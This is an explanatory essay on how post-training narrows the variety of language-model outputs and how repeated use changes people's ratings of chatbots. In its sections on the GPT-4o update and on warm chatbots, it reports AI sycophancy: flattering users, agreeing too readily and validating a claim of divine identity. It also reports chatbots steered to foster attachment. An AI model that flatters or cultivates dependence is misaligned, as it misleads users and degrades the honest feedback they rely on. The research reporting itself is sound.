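Most of these methods also compare several responses to the same prompt, though a user normally sees only one. DARLING compares a joke with seven others generated at the same time, and *Forty Shades of Blue* compares it with five. If the user asks again the next day, a more varied model avoids repeating itself only by chance. The exception among these methods is asking for "another one" in the same conversation, because the earlier jokes are then part of the prompt.

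A developer could adapt the nearest-neighbour reward to use memory by measuring each new story's distance from the stories the same user received over the past month, instead of from five stories written in parallel. The developer would still have to choose how much weight to give that distance, and the right weight for Ruth would be too high for Sam.

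## How alike the outputs of models and their users are

If a thousand people ask an assistant for a ghost story, each of them sees only one, so someone has to collect the stories and compare them to find out how alike they are. Researchers usually have a program turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow whose direction represents the text's meaning. They then measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 for arrows that point the same way and close to 0 for texts that have nothing in common. It is easy to calculate for millions of pairs, but no value obviously counts as too similar, and much of the dispute over AI and sameness is about what to compare the value with.

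### Where a model loses its variety

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of post-training, so outsiders can see which stages reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 of these copies each write 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tests, ranging from school mathematics to short stories. They measured how much the 16 responses differed in meaning and compared the result with that of the base model, which had no post-training.

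Two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same three stages with different data. Think reasons step by step before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Both versions first imitated example responses, then learned from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally earned rewards for answers that a program could check. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight to the last stage. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

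| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferences | Earning rewards | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before the models learned from any preferences. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early drop to its training examples, which came from only two other AI models. Instruct started from Think after it had imitated those examples, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and recovered about two fifths of the lost diversity. Some of that recovery may simply come from retraining a model that had narrowed. Still, the figures suggest that even a perfect record of people's preferences would not undo all the narrowing, because part of it comes from the examples a model imitates.

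The models with less varied outputs were also much better. On school mathematics problems, the base model got 56 per cent right on a single attempt, Instruct 80 per cent and Think 93 per cent. An AI judge preferred both versions' short stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero's stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only about half the time.

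In Think's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale that counts distinct phrases, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct responses only. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the drop remained, so nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong programs. On mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent did. Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

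### When asking for something else stops working

A narrow default does less harm if users can get something different by asking for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes two problems. One is default collapse, where a model keeps taking one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. The other is a loss of steerability, where the model can no longer take a different perspective when told to. If an assistant suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, its default is narrow but it is still steerable.

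Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The dilemmas covered six cultural differences of this kind, and each training run favoured one side of one difference. Models trained to imitate the favoured answers soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which had been left out of the training.

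The models also became harder to steer. When steering failed on a question, the model gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers asked for. Some copies that no longer picked the other side from a list could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened that ability too. At the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty were harder to steer.

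Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't identify the answer that matched a description of the other side. Training on that recognition task alone restored much of the steerability and mostly preserved the default. In principle, a developer could therefore keep the popular default and still serve people who ask for something else.

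The researchers deliberately skewed these models in one direction and don't claim that commercial assistants behave the same way, since training for commercial assistants combines many aims. But the distinction applies to any measurement of output diversity that uses a neutral prompt. Two models that open every ghost story with a storm by default get the same score, even if only one can write about a quiet morning when asked.

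### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that different models also give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

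Some of the overlaps were word for word. When asked for a description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Their most prominent example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, 1,250 metaphors from 25 models formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

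Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers. The judges often disagreed about which answer was better, as expected when many answers are acceptable. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people thought two answers were about equally good, or when they disagreed. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations usually weaken when the items compared differ less. But when a reward model scores two equally popular answers differently, training can magnify the gap.

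### What to compare the similarity with

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results and found several problems. They asked 15 models, most of them newer, for a metaphor about time and collected 50 responses from each. An AI model then read the 750 responses and listed what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of responses, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent because some responses offered several metaphors.

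The metaphors therefore formed one dominant group and many small ones, rather than two main clusters. The same was true of 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared from their study, of which 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. The flat map did not show this because it keeps only two of an embedding's many dimensions, and in the new data those two captured between 25 and 41 per cent of the variation. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

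This correction doesn't make the metaphors more varied. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river. If two people each received one of these responses at random, both would get a river about 72 per cent of the time. If the responses had been split evenly between rivers and weavers, their metaphors would have matched only half the time.

The more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues compare their figures with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2 and very easy to exceed. Whoever writes them, an introduction to an invented religion will have little in common with an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

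Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them were above 0.8. In the original study, about 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but that does not explain why pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often.

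The difference doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues built their comparison only from pairs with different ideas, so any group, including a group of people, would score higher if its members sometimes had the same idea. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. A fair test would ask people for metaphors too. The researchers tried this in a small pilot with online workers, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and didn't use them.

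Schaeffer and colleagues also question the conclusion that developers must change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues based it on the failure of one sampling method, but a reanalysis of data from the method's inventors suggests that it doesn't increase variety anyway. Changing the prompt did have some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

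Karouzos and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that users can't fix the problem without a change in training. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the variety of its outputs, but users could try many other things.

The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It calls the river and the weaver two "visually prominent regions" of the map, says that answers to different requests are not a matched baseline, and treats training as one part of a broader solution.

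Surveys and computer programs do have a human standard for comparison. Skobelev and colleagues, who trained small models to match the variety of human answers, divide the similarity among a model's responses by the similarity among people's. For surveys, similarity is how often two independent answers match, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Before that training, the ratios for programs ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across four models. Both Qwen models were below 1, so their programs were more varied than people's.

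The models' extra variety was not necessarily an advantage. Some of it may have come from programs that didn't work, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions.

The three models that repeated themselves most were furthest from the human level on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys that covered many countries. A little training on human answers could also move a model further from the human level. One model that started close to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered, and all four models needed about 3,000 examples to come within 10 per cent of the human level.

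### When people write with AI

Even if models give people similar suggestions, people's work may still vary, because they can edit or ignore them. Most later work builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. Some people wrote short stories alone, while others could get story ideas from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But when the researchers compared each story with the rest of its group, the stories written with AI ideas were more alike.

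*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of 28 studies. People working with AI did somewhat more creative work than people without it (Hedges' $g = 0.27$, where $g$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse ($g = -0.863$).

The diversity estimate comes from only six observations in four studies, with 1,017 participants. Two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, so the estimate doesn't independently confirm their result. The effects varied widely between studies. Removing the most extreme one shrinks the estimate to −0.656, but it stayed clearly negative whichever observation Holzner and colleagues removed. The evidence that diversity falls is therefore fairly good for these older models and tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

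Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared product ideas from GPT-4 with ideas that MBA students came up with without AI in 2021, before such tools were common. Both were asked to invent products for college students that would sell for 50 dollars or less. Young Americans then said how likely they were to buy each of 400 products, half from the students and half from GPT-4. The average likelihood was 40 per cent for the students' ideas and 46 to 49 per cent for GPT-4's, depending on whether its prompt included examples of good ideas. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

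GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite all 400 ideas to check whether the students' ideas seemed more varied only because the students wrote in different styles. After the rewriting, 80 to 90 per cent of the gap in similarity remained.

Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but none matched the students. One kept proposing desk organizers. Ideas pooled from four companies' models came very close, with a diversity score of 0.763 compared with 0.773 for the students. This seems to conflict with the warning in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models may not produce real variety, but the tasks were different. In this study, each model wrote long lists, and asking for a list made jokes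 more varied too. Diversity fell sharply when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for one idea in each of many separate conversations, as happens when separate users each ask for one idea.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied what people do when they can use AI as much or as little as they like. A hundred Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to an AI model. About half of the 55 used it to write little or none of their essay, including 12 who used it to write none, and the rest relied on it heavily.

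The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, separate from the essays by people without AI, and were 69 per cent more likely to take no side. Light users' essays were about as varied as those written without AI. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused all of the difference.

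A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts from the same essays. Eighty-six students wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three AI models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students made small changes that moved their essays in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved most of the essays in the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. Some of the models' edits changed an essay's conclusion.

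In the first experiment, heavy users of AI described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI described theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. A satisfaction rating alone would not have shown this loss, which the writers reported when asked.

### What one reader cannot see

Similarity between stories is harder to detect because no reader sees the stories that others get. If a hundred readers get the same good ghost story, their ratings look the same as those for a hundred different stories of equal quality.

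A well-read person may recognize a worn-out plot, just as the judges in the quotation study mostly avoided clichés. But she compares the story with what she has read before, not with what the other 99 readers are getting tonight, so she recognizes the plot only after it has spread.

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who chose to cause it. Suppose ten writers each contribute a story to an anthology. A reader who sees only one story gives it 10 points if the writer worked alone and 11 if the plot came from an AI. Someone who reads the whole anthology scores each story the same way, but subtracts 0.4 points from the total for every pair of AI plots, because those plots resemble each other.

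| Stories with AI plots | Sum of single ratings | Loss from resemblance | Value of the anthology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 1.2 | 101.8 |
| 6 | 106 | 6 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 18 | 92 |

The first writer to use AI for her plot adds a point to her story and takes none off the anthology. The tenth also adds a point to her own story, but its resemblance to the other nine takes 3.6 points off the anthology. Readers who see only her story will give it 11 points whatever the other writers do, so she has no reason to avoid using AI. The anthology is best with three AI plots, but if each writer follows the ratings, all ten will use AI.

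Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and ends up worse off. In the example, the comparison holds only if the writers share the loss, perhaps because a repetitive anthology sells fewer copies; otherwise, the writers benefit while the readers are worse off.

The result also depends on the reader losing 0.4 points for each pair of AI plots. If the loss were less than about 0.22 points, an anthology with ten AI plots would be better than one with none. The experiments measure how alike stories are, but not how much anyone loses from the similarity. Estimates of what shoppers gain from a wider choice of imports don't measure that loss either.

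### When likeness does harm

Similar outputs often do almost no harm. If a thousand people ask how to add up a column in a spreadsheet, they should all get the same correct formula. Ruth also enjoys her bedtime story just as much if a million other people hear it, though she may still want a more varied culture.

Convergence can be an improvement. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less likely people were to buy the product. They treat diversity only as a means of finding the best idea, so in their view a narrow set of ideas does no harm as long as it contains the best one.

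But their survey respondents considered one product at a time, so the results don't measure what an idea would be worth if ten companies launched the same desk organizer in the same month. For competing businesses, part of an idea's value is that rivals don't have it, and neither its inventor nor a survey respondent can judge that from the idea alone.

Similar answers also do harm when the common answer is wrong. People often ask twice to check an answer, but this helps only if the second answer can differ from the first. In the Olmo 3 study, taking the most common of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93 per cent of the time. But on a test built around common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most common answer was used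 than when it answered once. If thousands of people rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and others may take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

On questions where people reasonably disagree, a loss of variety also harms people who never used the model. Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety on a set of prompts that included contested topics, compared with 62 per cent on average. If many people let a model write their essays and more of those essays take no side, readers will find fewer arguments for either side and get a less accurate idea of what other people think. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures can't show which viewpoints disappear. A model could vary its arguments and still leave out a minority's position, or say much the same thing each time and include it.

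Whether anyone corrects the repetition depends on who sees all the outputs. A manager who commissions a hundred product ideas sees the repetition and is worse off for it, so she has a reason to combine several models or ask for longer lists. A hundred students who each ask for one essay topic have no such reason. Their teacher reads all hundred essays but doesn't rate the assistant's answers.

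## What repeated use of AI systems has shown

Someone who talks to the same assistant every weekday for a month reads many of its replies and can tire of them. Researchers have begun to follow such users and collect their ratings over time. OpenAI has also described two habits that ChatGPT developed in training and many users came to dislike.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census by age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model's replies were aimed at forming a relationship with them.

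They did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the vector makes the model joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the model, and each participant used the same one throughout. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can persuade a model to drop its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model barely changed, while models with only written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

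The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and how helpful the model was, and how much they liked it.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Less than half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, so some people came to like a manner that had put them off at first. People also preferred the moderately relationship-seeking version, set at 0.5, to the strongest one, set at 1.

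Warmth made almost no difference to helpfulness ratings. The average ratings for warm and cold models were within a quarter of a point of each other, and the gap did not reliably change over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasure of a friendly manner but kept a steady view of how useful the model was. That is true of the comparison between warm and cold models, but helpfulness ratings could fall for other reasons. In conversations about emotions, they dropped by about 0.28 points per session.

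This is the best direct evidence that a first rating of an AI model can overstate its later appeal. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suspect that immediate ratings in general have this problem, because fluent writing impresses people before they have tried to use the answer. In the trial, the first ratings exaggerated the warm versions' lead, but the order was right. A developer who wanted the more engaging model would have chosen a warm one on both the first day and the last. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared early in the seventh week, but nobody measured that.

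The size of the lead still matters when a developer has to weigh it against something else. Suppose a warm manner has a drawback, perhaps that it makes the model too ready to agree, and the developer rates that drawback at 6 points. A lead of 11 points outweighs it, but a lead of 4 does not.

The trial can't show that people wanted more novelty, because none of its groups got a more varied model than the others. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics, so the subject could change daily while the model's manner stayed the same. Ratings of the warm versions may have fallen because their jokes and personal disclosures became repetitive. People may equally have decided that the friendliness was fake, in which case new jokes would not have helped. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the warmth constant and vary the jokes.

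Memory also had no reliable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, although they clearly noticed when it remembered them. The researchers had told the model to use what it knew about the person, which is different from telling it not to repeat itself.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, how strongly they are driven to seek it or continue with it. The two usually go together, but a person with a gambling habit may enjoy gambling less each year and feel a stronger urge to do it.

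Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even though people found those versions less engaging over time. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also said they were more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, by about 6 points out of 100. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and came back a month later, and the relationship-seeking versions had no clear effect on their intention to seek companionship from AI.

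At the end of the month, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

Over the same weeks, people felt less connected to the model and less understood by it. Their emotional and social health was no better with a warm version than with a cold one. The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen:

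| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The worrying group is the 23 per cent who wanted the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But 59 per cent of participants liked their model more as the month went on, so the average decline in liking for the warm versions hides large differences between people.

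The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence on engagingness. It relies on one question that each person answered four times, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, which may have made some of them sad.

Even so, the distinction between wanting and liking matters when inferring preferences for variety from behaviour. How often someone returns measures wanting, while a rating after each conversation is closer to measuring liking. In the reanalysed song experiment, listeners went back to songs they were rating lower, and a chatbot's users might do the same. A history-conditioned comparison could then favour more of the same if people are asked what they want next rather than how much they enjoyed what they last received.

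### Ratings that rise with use

In other studies, people's opinion of an AI system improved. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), for example, describes a 14-day test of a companion called PAIR, in which the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. People kept using PAIR about as often, but their opening messages got about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. The higher ratings suggest that people had learned how little they needed to type, though they may instead have been losing interest.

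*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports modest improvements in how people saw an exercise-coaching chatbot during a six-week study, but 18 participants did not complete the study. If people who get bored are more likely to drop out, the average rating among those who remain can rise even if nobody likes the chatbot more than before. Kirk and colleagues' trial has less of this problem, since 91 per cent of those who began the conversations finished the month.

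First impressions can also mislead in more complicated ways. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who used the AI companion services Replika or Character.ai. They then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no designed personality. Each week, participants answered the same questions about this chatbot that they had answered about their own companion, including how intelligent it seemed and how attached they felt to it.

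In the first week, people rated the new chatbot much like their own companion on many of the 22 measures. The gap widened in the second week and began to narrow in the third. For perceived intelligence, the new chatbot was level with people's own companions in the first week, 0.8 points lower in the second, 0.5 lower in the third and 0.2 lower in the fourth. Hwang and colleagues count 16 of the 22 measures as converging by the fourth week, though a clear gap remained on some of these, including the intensity of the relationship.

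The researchers think people carried over expectations from their existing companions, which would explain the generous first ratings. Ratings fell in the second week and had risen again by the fourth, so a developer who tested the chatbot only in the first or second week would have misjudged its later ratings. However, only 84 people were left by the fourth week, so some of the rise may have come from less interested people leaving. The questions also covered closeness and attachment more than enjoyment, and none directly measured boredom.

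Continued use is not evidence of benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, and 439 people answered the second survey. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them later, but sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The survey can't show that the chatbots caused the lower well-being, because lonely people may keep using a companion and feel worse for other reasons.

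### When use changes what people want

Most of the satiation models treat a person's underlying taste as fixed, so a break restores their enjoyment. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that using an AI model can change the taste itself. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues.

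| Topics discussed | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent overall, and fell most among those who discussed personal topics. It hardly changed in the non-personal group, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone probably does not explain the drop. People seem to have learned something from the personal conversations. In the paper's shorter experiments, talking to an AI about an emotional experience for five minutes raised people's opinion of the support it could give, including among those who had asked for a human.

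In the same experiments, people rated AI support above human support only if they had initially chosen the AI, although the AI's replies were equally empathetic either way. A rating of one reply therefore depends partly on whether the rater wanted to talk to a machine, and a month of use can change that preference.

The study provides less evidence about boredom. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded those who missed many daily tasks or used ChatGPT very little, which would probably include anyone who got tired of the conversations and stopped.

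### Owners who notice repetition

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a desire for novelty by studying people who watch one AI system produce text for weeks. It examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and human owners set them up. Owners give their agents instructions and source material, which they can change at any time.

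The researchers measured how far apart in meaning an agent's posts from the same week were. The average distance was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a person posting on Reddit and about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different people. During an agent's first four weeks, the distance fell by about 0.013 per week. That decline is small compared with the gap between agents and people, but Reddit users showed no decline over the same period.

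Lai and colleagues then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner had been "looking for something weird to happen" and hoped for an original thought. Another started his agent on the topic of food affordability, noticed it kept responding to the same things, and broadened the topic to finance. But one said he valued consistency because he did not want unpleasant surprises, and another hardly cared what his agent wrote as long as it earned points and nobody flagged it as spam.

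In the survey, 69 per cent of the owners of more varied agents named originality among the three qualities they judged by, compared with 39 per cent of the owners of less varied ones, who more often chose accuracy. Yet 60 per cent of the first group and 71 per cent of the second said they often saw different agents make the same point. Seeing the whole sequence and noticing repetition in it is therefore not enough to make someone want a different one.

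The interviewers concluded that some owners valued novelty for its own sake. Some of the quotations fit that conclusion, but others sound more like a wish to learn. One owner preferred posts that made a point he hadn't thought of, and he would presumably have liked random nonsense less, even if it was equally new.

These people are also far from typical. They are enthusiasts who chose to run an agent on an experimental network, all 11 interviewees were men, and the survey covered only agents that were already more distinctive than average. The study also cannot show what caused what, because owners who value originality may work harder to keep an agent varied, or owners whose agents surprise them may come to value surprises. The evidence shows that some users want variety from an AI system and will put effort into getting it, but not how common such users are.

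### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

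According to OpenAI's more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

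Fortune quoted Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, who guessed that this was a "New Coke phenomenon". In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with a sweeter one that had done well in taste tests, then brought the old one back after customers protested. A common explanation is that a drink that is pleasant for a sip can be too sweet for a whole can. Similarly, people might prefer the more flattering of two replies but tire of flattery when every reply contains it.

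That is plausible, but OpenAI's accounts include no ratings over time to test it. One report suggests otherwise. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cited four employees who said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. Returning the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it still favoured the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. If flattery increases wanting more than it increases liking, a company that measures long-term satisfaction by counting visits could make the same mistake.

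### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI investigated its models' new habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose again with later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy writing had also favoured mentions of such creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problems without them.

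The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks this may have been partly due to a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's output, developers use some of that output as training examples, and the model becomes more inclined to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its training examples contained many mentions of the creatures, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had.

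OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". That is compatible with the later complaints if enjoyment falls with repetition. Suppose a reader gets 1 point of enjoyment from the first goblin of the month, and each one after that is worth 0.1 points less than the one before. Her total is 5.5 points after ten goblins, zero after 21, and -13.5 after 30. Raters who each see only one reply would give every goblin the full point, so their ratings would not reflect this decline.

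Boredom may not be the only reason a model's jokes become less funny with repetition. The first time a model mentions a goblin, it looks like a joke that suits the question. After the twentieth, the reader knows that the model would have mentioned one anyway, so even an apt goblin is less funny. Repeated praise loses its value in a similar way. Suppose half of a novelist's chapters are good. If an assistant praises nine tenths of the good chapters and one tenth of the bad ones, a chapter it praises has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If it praises every chapter, that chance is 50 per cent, the same as if she had not asked.

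People can also get annoyed by repetition they see in other people's conversations. Someone who has seen goblins only twice in her own conversations may get sick of them after seeing hundreds in other people's screenshots. OpenAI's employees, who see far more of its models' output than most users, were among those who reported the problem.

To stop ChatGPT's overuse of goblins, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the rule, which also bans mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless clearly relevant. The rule is effective against a habit that developers already know about, but it doesn't account for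 how many goblins a reader has already seen.

### Whether better single ratings would have been enough

Both cases may have been ordinary mistakes in setting rewards. If so, OpenAI needed more careful ratings of single responses rather than ratings of whole months of use.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was mostly visible in single replies. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant can be sycophantic in one sentence. Fortune describes a reply that told a user they were claiming "identity as God" and called this powerful. A careful rater could mark that down without seeing anything else the model had written. Similarly, a rater who recognizes a bad chapter can penalize praise for it, which would make the assistant's praise informative again. OpenAI's main reward had been restraining sycophancy before the update weakened its influence. The problem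 also became obvious to the company within two days of the full release, which left little time for users to grow bored gradually.

But collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have been enough. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, in which advice that validated participants' actions made them less willing to repair conflicts with others, yet participants preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. Better single ratings would therefore have to come from people who judge whether the praise is deserved, rather than from those who receive it.

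The goblin metaphors are harder to explain as a simple error, because a rater who likes an apt one in a single reply hasn't made a mistake. The rater also can't tell from that reply how many others contain one. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires, and they note that identifying one takes repeated observations. OpenAI found the goblin tic by counting words across many responses.

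Still, a more neutral reward would have prevented most of the trouble. Suppose a model initially mentions a goblin in one reply in 10,000. If goblins neither raise nor lower the score, the formula for the best possible assistant leaves that rate unchanged. If a goblin adds 1 point and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and 69 per cent of replies contain one. The reward that prevents the habit is therefore zero, even though the reader in the example values her first goblin at 1 point.

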